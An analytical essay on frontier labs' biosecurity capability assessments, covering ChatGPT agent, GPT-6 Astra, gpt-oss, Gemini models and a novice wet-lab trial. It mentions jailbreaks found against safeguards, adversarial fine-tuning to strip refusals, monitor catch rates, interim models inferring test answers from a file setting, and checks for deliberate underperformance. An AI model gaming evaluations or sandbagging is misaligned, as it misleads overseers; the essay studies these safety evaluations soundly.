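The experts' predictions are weaker support for a High designation than they first appear, because High concerns people with only a basic technical background, and the experts expected the largest gains among people above that level. They had also used the model themselves for a few hours and were predicting what other people could do with it. In its capability assessment, OpenAI used these predictions in place of a trial that would have measured what those people could do.

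### A trial with novices, but not of the unrestricted model

OpenAI ran a controlled comparison with novices and reported it under safeguards, because the participants used a pre-release version of the product with its protections in place.

The first round used experienced red-teamers with no background in biosafety. A contractor then recruited people trained in science or engineering but not biology. These participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent before taking two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a known biological threat. They took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with both search engines and ChatGPT agent.

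| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| On a toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| On a bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the agent's effect was larger. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99.

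A non-significant result is often weak evidence either way, as in the early trials. Here the p-values are so close to 1 that they are evidence against an effect as large as 0.6 standard deviations. The evidence against smaller effects is much weaker. By a rough calculation from the published margins, access to the agent could have changed the average toxin score by between -3 and +15 points, and the upper figure is a third of the control group's score. For the other quiz, the range is about -13 to +11 points. If readers take "significant" to mean "important", OpenAI overstated the result when it wrote elsewhere in the card that novices were "unable to gain significant uplift".

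The result also can't show whether the model needed High safeguards, because the novices used it with safeguards on. It isn't very good evidence that the safeguards worked, either. The agent may have added little because it withheld dangerous answers, or because an hour was too short for anyone to benefit from it. A third group using the helpful-only version would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, and comparing that group with the search-engine group would have been the uplift trial that the capability assessment lacked. OpenAI had the helpful-only version and, judging by the group sizes, more than 80 participants.

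OpenAI had said in its April framework that it is a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on a model with safeguards and treat a low score as proof that the safeguards work. The novice trial comes close to this, but OpenAI presented it only as additional reassurance alongside more direct tests.

### Small steps that add up

OpenAI's main reason for its decision was that ChatGPT agent incrementally improved on models that had already been on the cusp of High. It argued that each recent increase might look minor in isolation, but "collectively, we believe that steps like these can move the model across" the threshold.

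This is a sound response to the frog-boiling problem that Anthropic warned about in May. To avoid it, a developer has to compare each model with a fixed point, not only with its predecessor.

OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline. But none of the capability tests compared novices who had ChatGPT agent with novices who had only those tools. The safeguards trial came closer, since its control group had search engines but no language models. The argument about small steps therefore shows that OpenAI was right not to be reassured by the small size of the latest improvement, but it doesn't show how much earlier models had improved on the 2021 baseline or how far they remained from High capability.

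The case for treating ChatGPT agent as High capability depends mostly on the claim that earlier models were on the cusp. OpenAI had declared o3 below High only a month before and published no estimate of how far below the threshold it was. Slightly better literature searches might be enough to cross the threshold if o3 was very close to it, but not if o3 was some way off. The benchmark scores are consistent with either possibility.

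OpenAI also didn't name any result that would have led to the opposite decision. It treated ChatGPT agent as High even though virology scores didn't rise, the model remained below the median expert on ProtocolQA, and the experts had doubts about inexperienced users. Perhaps a model with no improvement anywhere would have stayed below High. But once OpenAI has accepted that one model may have crossed the High threshold, the same reasoning applies to every successor that is at least as capable, so that reasoning alone can justify turning safeguards on but not off.

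That is acceptable for a precaution if unnecessary safeguards do little harm and another kind of evidence can justify removing them. OpenAI didn't claim that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold, and this would be a poor argument for that claim.

### Who decided, and what the designation required

For a release like this one, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses a report on the test results to recommend a capability level, then uses a second report to judge whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. For ChatGPT agent, the group recommended High and found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the safeguards report but withheld details that might help attackers.

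Under OpenAI's framework, the group only advises. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It may do this only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, it announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Nothing in the system card suggests that OpenAI relied on this clause in July.

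Treating ChatGPT agent as High capability required safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls against theft of the model. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse any help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical instructions for biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier checks all the agent's traffic for conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether a response is safe to show. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can ban or, in extreme cases, report to the police.

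OpenAI published figures for how well these layers worked. On difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the model alone gave a safe response 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not classed as High. On a deliberately hard test set, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases, so the figures don't show how often the monitor inconveniences a typical biologist.

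Outside testers also attacked the complete system. The UK AI Security Institute found seven general methods of defeating early versions. OpenAI reported fixing all of them before launch but conceded that someone might find another later. Its case for release depended partly on its threat model, in which an attacker needs the model's help for weeks or months, giving OpenAI time to notice.

OpenAI went beyond the High threshold by designing its safeguards to also cover people who already had expertise and wanted to make a known weapon, because experts who helped with the threat model were also worried about this group. This was a sensible addition, since OpenAI's seven testers expected larger gains for people with laboratory experience than for beginners.

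### How High became the default

OpenAI has since continued to treat its main closed models as High. It did so for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025, again as a precaution, while describing the model as "near" the threshold. It handled gpt-oss, an open-weight model released the same month, differently. In September 2026 it still described the High treatment of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, as a precaution. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the two models OpenAI launched that November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also rated High in biology and chemistry.

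The evidence is easier to follow in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which, unlike the July 2025 card, gives an "indicative threshold" for each of the four tests used for High. OpenAI expects safety training to make a model refuse some questions, so the 2026 card also gives a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
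|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

TroubleshootingBench is a newer test with 156 questions about protocols that scientists have used themselves and that aren't available online. OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and concludes it should treat the model as High. ChatGPT agent would have missed the ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge thresholds, so OpenAI applied the label in 2025 on weaker benchmark evidence than it had for Astra.

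Whether Astra would have reached 80% on the tacit-knowledge test depends on the questions it refused to answer. The published percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Reaching 80% takes 48 correct answers, so Astra would have had to get ten of the 16 refused questions right. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the refused questions may have been harder. OpenAI could have checked by giving this test to the helpful-only version of Astra that it used elsewhere in the same assessment.

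The thresholds are also not uniform. OpenAI describes three of the four as 80th-percentile expert scores, but for tacit knowledge it uses the higher consensus score. The 80th-percentile score on that test was 63%, which every model in the July 2025 comparison had already beaten. In the ChatGPT agent card, however, OpenAI called the 54% for ProtocolQA the consensus score. These choices don't change the overall verdict on Astra, but they can affect whether a model passes a single test.

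ProtocolQA is the only one of the four current tests on which Astra is below the threshold. Although Astra is far more capable than ChatGPT agent and came more than a year later, it still scored slightly below the median expert. Perhaps models are worse at this kind of troubleshooting, although Astra did well on the similar TroubleshootingBench. Another possibility is that the questions or the marking limit how high any model can score. OpenAI doesn't explain why the results on the two tests differ. It is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test because models may have saturated them. If it does, the virology test would be the only remaining test on which Astra is above the threshold.

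More benchmarks of this sort can't resolve the doubt about novices, and OpenAI seems to accept this. It wrote of Astra that further wet-lab uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI had now named a type of evidence that could end the High designation, which it hadn't done in July 2025, but it didn't say how small the uplift would have to be. It also mentioned "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among the evidence it considers, but the card's biology assessment includes no results from them, so a reader can't tell whether they support the High designation or count against it.

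OpenAI has continued to add laboratory-related tests of models. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The benchmark may show whether an agent would be a useful assistant, but no novices take part in it.

The role of outside testers has changed too. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct step up. Its most important finding was that, with the separate classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on one of SecureBio's hazardous-task benchmarks, where earlier models had often refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. SecureBio had received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November,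 four days before the release. When a developer already treats every new flagship as High, three weeks of outside testing are likely to be more useful for finding a fault like this than for reconsidering whether the model meets the threshold.

A developer can treat a model as High capability and still set different restrictions for different users. In July 2025 OpenAI was planning a programme to give vetted biologists a less restricted agent that would still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life scientists, lists trust-based access among the safeguards. Arrangements like this make a precaution easier to keep in place for years, but they don't settle whether it was necessary.

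### Ruling out the Critical level

As High classifications have become routine at OpenAI, the more consequential biology decision is now whether a model reaches the next level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Wrongly classifying a model as Critical would therefore be far more disruptive than wrongly classifying one as High.

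OpenAI claims to have shown that its recent models are below Critical capability in biology, but it has never claimed to have shown that they are below High. To rule out Critical, it identifies abilities a model would need to reach that level, such as designing new pathogens, and tests the model on harmless stand-ins for them. For GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, it used four prediction tasks based on experimental data.

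| Task | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral vectors | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not reported | 0.529 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Virus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses and their hosts (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | Not reported |

Astra missed all four thresholds and clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol only on the second task. It closed about a third of the gap to the threshold there, so a few more improvements of that size would reach it. Because OpenAI compares each model with a fixed score, it should notice gradual drift as long as it keeps the same tasks and thresholds.

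OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and advice from outside experts, 14 of whom it surveyed for the three new tasks. It admits that choosing thresholds is difficult and expects to change both them and the methods. It also acknowledges that the cell-entry task is less directly relevant to threats than the design problem it represents. This matters less for ruling out Critical capability than for showing that a model has it, provided that a model capable of the dangerous work would also do well on the cell-entry task. Nobody has tested that assumption on a model known to be at the Critical level, because no such model exists.

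One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model wasn't told how many to expect. Astra scored 0.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and the threshold was 30%. If a correct answer means naming only the true binder, picking one protein at random each time would score 20%. Astra's zero probably reflects how it approached the task more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had worked out the number of binders from the name of a file setting. It decided to replace the test, partly because of problems like this.

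There is stronger evidence that the GPT-6 models have some ability in this area. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding for model-designed proteins across five targets. SecureBio had also found that Astra was the first model it tested to produce designable proteins within the limits of its design task. Neither result contradicts the rating, because designing a protein that binds to something falls far short of designing a pathogen, but both are reasons not to conclude much from the zero.

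For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added exploratory tests of other parts of the Critical definition. Two pandemic scientists tried to get new threat ideas from a helpful-only version of the model and found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This is reassuring, but the scientists used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, whereas the part of the Critical definition being tested concerns help for an expert.

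A second exploratory test bears on whether a model could do the whole job without human help. The company Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and run a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. The tasks would take several weeks in a real laboratory, and the model got no guidance once the simulation began. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be concerning, so for now the Safety Advisory Group can consider the result but can't use it to rule anything out.

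## August 2025: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 5 August 2025, 19 days after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of *open-weight* models that anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware. Four days earlier, Google DeepMind had launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a closed model for hard reasoning problems. Neither company published a trial of how much its model would help a novice. Google DeepMind responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier that year. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was below the High threshold.

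### Why open weights change the decision

The main safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent work only because the developer runs the model and can filter conversations, ban accounts and fix weaknesses as people find them. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that these safeguards don't apply once the weights are public. Determined attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI could not add protections or withdraw access. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

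A developer therefore can't use precautionary activation for an open model. It has to choose between releasing the model and holding it back, and it can't reverse a release. The evidence also has to remain valid for longer, because attackers can keep applying better methods to the same weights for years.

OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data, which is harder to undo than a refusal. It also roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had this reduction. If OpenAI couldn't rely on either refusals or data filtering, its case for release had to be that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

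### Estimating the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by modifying gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI trained adversarial versions of the model to comply with any request and to do as well as possible in biology. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what it could do after an attacker modified it. OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars of computing power, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

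This test was more demanding than the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, where it removed the model's refusals but reported no extra training in biology. The table compares the adversarial version of gpt-oss with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
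|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Above a rough baseline of 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Below the median expert (42%) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
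| Four SecureBio tests, on average | No combined baseline | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |

(In the model card, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge as well. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so the two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable.)

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training. The argument rested mostly on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. The version of gpt-oss trained this way was no better than o3 overall.

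As with ChatGPT agent, the argument depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold, which OpenAI had never disclosed. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, called o3 close to High. If o3 was only just below the threshold, so was a model that roughly matched it. Wallace and colleagues admit that some of their scores have margins of error of several percentage points. They also list ways their training might have failed to bring out the model's full ability.

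### How much depended on protocol errors

METR noticed that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in protocols. (This count must use the lower of the two expert baselines for tacit knowledge, since o3 didn't reach the consensus score.) ProtocolQA therefore seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High, and METR asked for more checks on it. OpenAI corrected the test, ran all the models again and added a similar test, TroubleshootingBench. Every model fell short of the expert baseline on both tests.

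The reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. ProtocolQA was the only one of the original four tests on which o3 still scored below all the expert baselines.

It is sensible for a rule-out test to look for poor troubleshooting, since novices' experiments will often fail. But the baseline on ProtocolQA comes from PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. A model can do worse than these scientists and still know far more than a beginner, because the gap between them can be large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, experts scored more than four times as high as novices with only the internet. The results show that gpt-oss was no substitute for an experienced scientist at this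 kind of work, but they are much weaker evidence that it wouldn't give a novice meaningful help.

### Was this consistent with ChatGPT agent?

ChatGPT agent had also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, but in July OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. In August, OpenAI used the same kind of shortfall as part of the evidence that gpt-oss was below High, although, unlike with ChatGPT agent, it couldn't correct a mistake after release.

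OpenAI can fairly reply that the models differed. SecureBio had found ChatGPT agent better than o3 at tasks that involved finding and combining many sources, whereas it rated the adversarial gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth. A threshold could fall between ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss. gpt-oss also can't process images, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on them.

But when METR asked for clear criteria for High, OpenAI said it relied on "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". Safeguards are relevant to how risky a release would be, but it is strange to consider them when judging what a model can do. If OpenAI was judging risk, the absence of safeguards should count against an open model. METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds"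 for biology, but didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them.

OpenAI later published four marks for GPT-6 Astra, which allow a partial check of its gpt-oss classification. The adversarial gpt-oss would have missed at least three of them, on ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. That supports the classification, but ChatGPT agent would also have missed the marks on ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. If OpenAI had stated a rule such as "High if a model passes most of the tests", it would be much easier to see whether it had treated the two models alike.

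The High label also had very different consequences for the two models. Many of the safeguards for High were already running when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, so caution required fairly little extra work. It's hard to see how an open model could meet OpenAI's requirements for High, so the same caution about gpt-oss would probably have meant not releasing it. OpenAI doesn't say that this difference influenced its classification.

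### What other open models already offered

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to the danger because other open models were nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI couldn't intervene after the release. The argument has some logic, since withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can already download an equally capable one.

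The comparison is irrelevant to whether gpt-oss is High, though, because OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, not other recent models.

The evidence for the comparison was reasonable but changed during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the adversarially trained version of gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with that version. OpenAI hadn't given any of these other models the same adversarial training, so it probably underestimated what they could do if misused. This strengthens its claim that gpt-oss added little. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss beat the other open models even before adversarial training.

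If every developer reasons this way, risk can build up gradually. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any clear jump. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What the reviewers could and couldn't do

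METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted, while METR counted eight, apparently because it considered its request for clear criteria only partly met.

The review improved the tests, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI asked METR for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and didn't ask whether it should release the weights. The review also didn't consider better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publish the resulting model.

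METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the paper's draft and published versions. METR had used that reference in discussing how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear criteria.

### Deep Think and Google DeepMind's early alert

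Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", making that actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event than someone who doesn't use generative AI.

Google DeepMind also sets an *alert threshold* below each critical level. Under the framework in force that summer, a model triggers the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If the critical level is *T*, and *g* is the most that ability is likely to grow between rounds, the alert threshold should be at about *T* − *g*. Google DeepMind doesn't give values for *T* or *g* in its assessment of Deep Think, and it relied on expert judgment to decide that the model had reached the CBRN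 alert threshold.

It used several kinds of evidence:

- Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark reported, including parts of LAB-Bench and an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.
- On open-ended questions, specialists found its answers often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before. But the model didn't consistently get them through all the most difficult steps of an attack.
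- Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.
- Independent testers, who hadn't finished by the launch, reported better planning and some actionable technical detail. They also found errors that only an expert would notice.

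The experts' assessment and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for the alert. As with ChatGPT agent, the experts were predicting how much the model would help other people. But Google DeepMind asked them about an attacker's chance of success, which is close to what the threshold covers, although their estimates of that chance without the model varied.

Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and it could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. It launched the model with measures to block dangerous answers, limits on use, monitoring with human review, and the ability to disable accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal argument that these measures were enough. The company's security already met the standard for the critical level, so the finding required no new protection for the model's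 weights.

### Gemini 3 Pro: a finding reversed

Three months later, Google DeepMind announced in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the critical level after all. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had withdrawn its own precautionary finding by then. Google DeepMind's explanation is a single sentence, so outsiders can't tell what new evidence or reasoning settled the question.

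Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert, although it was newer and did significantly better on LAB-Bench than Deep Think. This is partly because Google DeepMind (2025) had published a new version of its framework in September. The critical level now required uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind described the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" than one based mainly on what a model can do in isolation. That may well be right, but because the definition changed, the two results don't show that the risk fell between August and November. It's also unclear which definition the company used when it cleared Deep Think.

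The evidence was also broader than in August, which is the other part of the explanation. Experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers in each scenario with a baseline answer from the internet and found minimal uplift, mostly in time saved. Outside testers thought the model might save time for people with technical training, but would have little value for those with less training and would sometimes make them do worse. Its results on the Virology Capabilities Test did not differ significantly from those of earlier Gemini models.

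Google DeepMind also considered a human uplift study for the first time in these decisions. Panoplia Laboratories was running a randomised wet-lab trial, coordinated and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. This was probably the 153-person trial that Hong and colleagues published the following February. Google DeepMind had only preliminary results, and the Gemini model in the trial was the older 2.5 Pro. The company listed the trial among its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro showed no sign of dangerous uplift, but a finding that a weaker model didn't help is little reassurance about a stronger one. The trial was more useful for checking whether good answers to written questions lead to success in the laboratory.

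Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though it had found the model below both levels. Under an explicit rule in the new framework, if the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards, with a margin for the limits of its tests.

### Gemini 4 and a second kind of early level

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added *tracked capability levels* to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Like the original alert, they lie below the critical levels. The alert warns that a critical level may be near, while a tracked level marks a risk that is significant in its own right and triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the earlier attention to risk but objects that the line between "significant" and "severe"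 CBRN harm isn't clear. Without a clear line, the company could have as much trouble deciding which of the two levels a model has reached as it had in placing Deep Think.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly has separate CBRN assessments for the tracked and critical levels. It also covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which would undermine any conclusion that it was below either level.

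Google announced on 30 September that it would restrict access to Argon and withhold it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Whichever risk prompted this, a restricted release lets the developer widen access if the evidence is reassuring and stop if it isn't. OpenAI gave up that choice when it released gpt-oss with open weights.

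### What an alert adds to a single threshold

A developer with only one threshold has to decide whether a model has crossed it when the evidence is least clear. An alert set below that threshold is easier to judge, and the developer can respond by testing more often and preparing safeguards, without having to claim that the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's alert for cyberattacks worked this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach it, and the company added safeguards and tested more often. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro were also above the alert but still below the critical level.

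In biology, the alert gave no such advance notice. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach it, and in the same assessment Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. An alert at *T* − *g* gives time to prepare only if no single release improves on the last by more than *g*, and releases can follow each other quickly. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, four weeks after it restricted access to Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

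An alert could be most valuable for open models. A developer could decide never to publish the weights of a model that reaches the alert, because it couldn't reverse the release if later tests went badly. OpenAI had described models like o3 as on the cusp of High, but that description didn't limit what it could release. The adversarial gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to keep gpt-oss closed under such a rule.

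## The Active Site laboratory trial, published February 2026

The developers made their mid-2025 decisions without results from any large laboratory trial, but one was under way. From 26 June to 22 August, 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to teach themselves molecular biology, half with help from language models. During those eight weeks, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss, and Google DeepMind launched Deep Think. The organiser, a nonprofit called Active Site, was then known as Panoplia Laboratories, so this is the trial Google DeepMind cited in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

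Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that people with AI models were no more likely than those without them to complete the main sequence of tasks.

AI companies had an interest in the outcome and some influence on the trial. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped to pay for it, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Active Site consulted its funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. It registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. These precautions make it hard for a funder to bias the result.

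### How the trial worked

Participants could have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They were close to the novices Anthropic and OpenAI have in mind, though most hadn't yet finished a degree.

Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. Their only training was in safety, plus a four-hour introduction to using language models. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but couldn't ask another person for help or study at home.

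The control group had search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers. Active Site blocked all language models for this group, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added in August. All the models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring their capabilities than the help an ordinary customer would get.

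Participants could switch between models, so the trial gives a single result for all the models together. Claude models produced only about a quarter of the text. Even if the result had been very precise, Anthropic could not have used it to determine whether Opus 4 alone was below its threshold.

The five tasks covered skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began by measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (pipetting). The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The fifth task was measuring a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

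### Results

The table combines figures from the paper with completion rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers. A ratio above 1 favours the group with models.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
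| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |

The percentages in the last row represent four people in the group with models and five in the other group. One more success in the group with models would have made the two percentages almost equal.

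Models seemed to help most clearly with cell culture. Participants with models also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates widened to 79.7% with models against 62.5% without (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double the P-values. They also didn't correct for testing several tasks, on the grounds that each task measures a different skill. The cell culture result is suggestive, and it is reasonable to expect a smaller gap if the trial is repeated.

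Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. In this model, results on one task inform the estimates for the others, and some people can be better at laboratory work in general. For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated that access to language models made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that access helped at all was about 86%. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 times, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

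Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason for some caution, although the other versions of the statistical model they tried gave similar pooled estimates. The pooled figure also depends partly on fairly easy tasks. Since 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, the ratio for that task couldn't have been higher than about 1.8 even if everyone with an AI model had succeeded.

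People with models also tended to get further before failing. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them completed each of 21 steps, the exception being the final step in cloning. (Active Site counts the steps differently and gives 16 out of 17.) The steps aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who completes the fifth step of a task has normally completed the first four. A further analysis that accounted for this ordering put the probability of a benefit at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

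Success was also concentrated in a few people. In each group, more participants finished all three core tasks than the 1% to 2% expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at another. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but those who used the models more were not.

### What a null result of this size can bear

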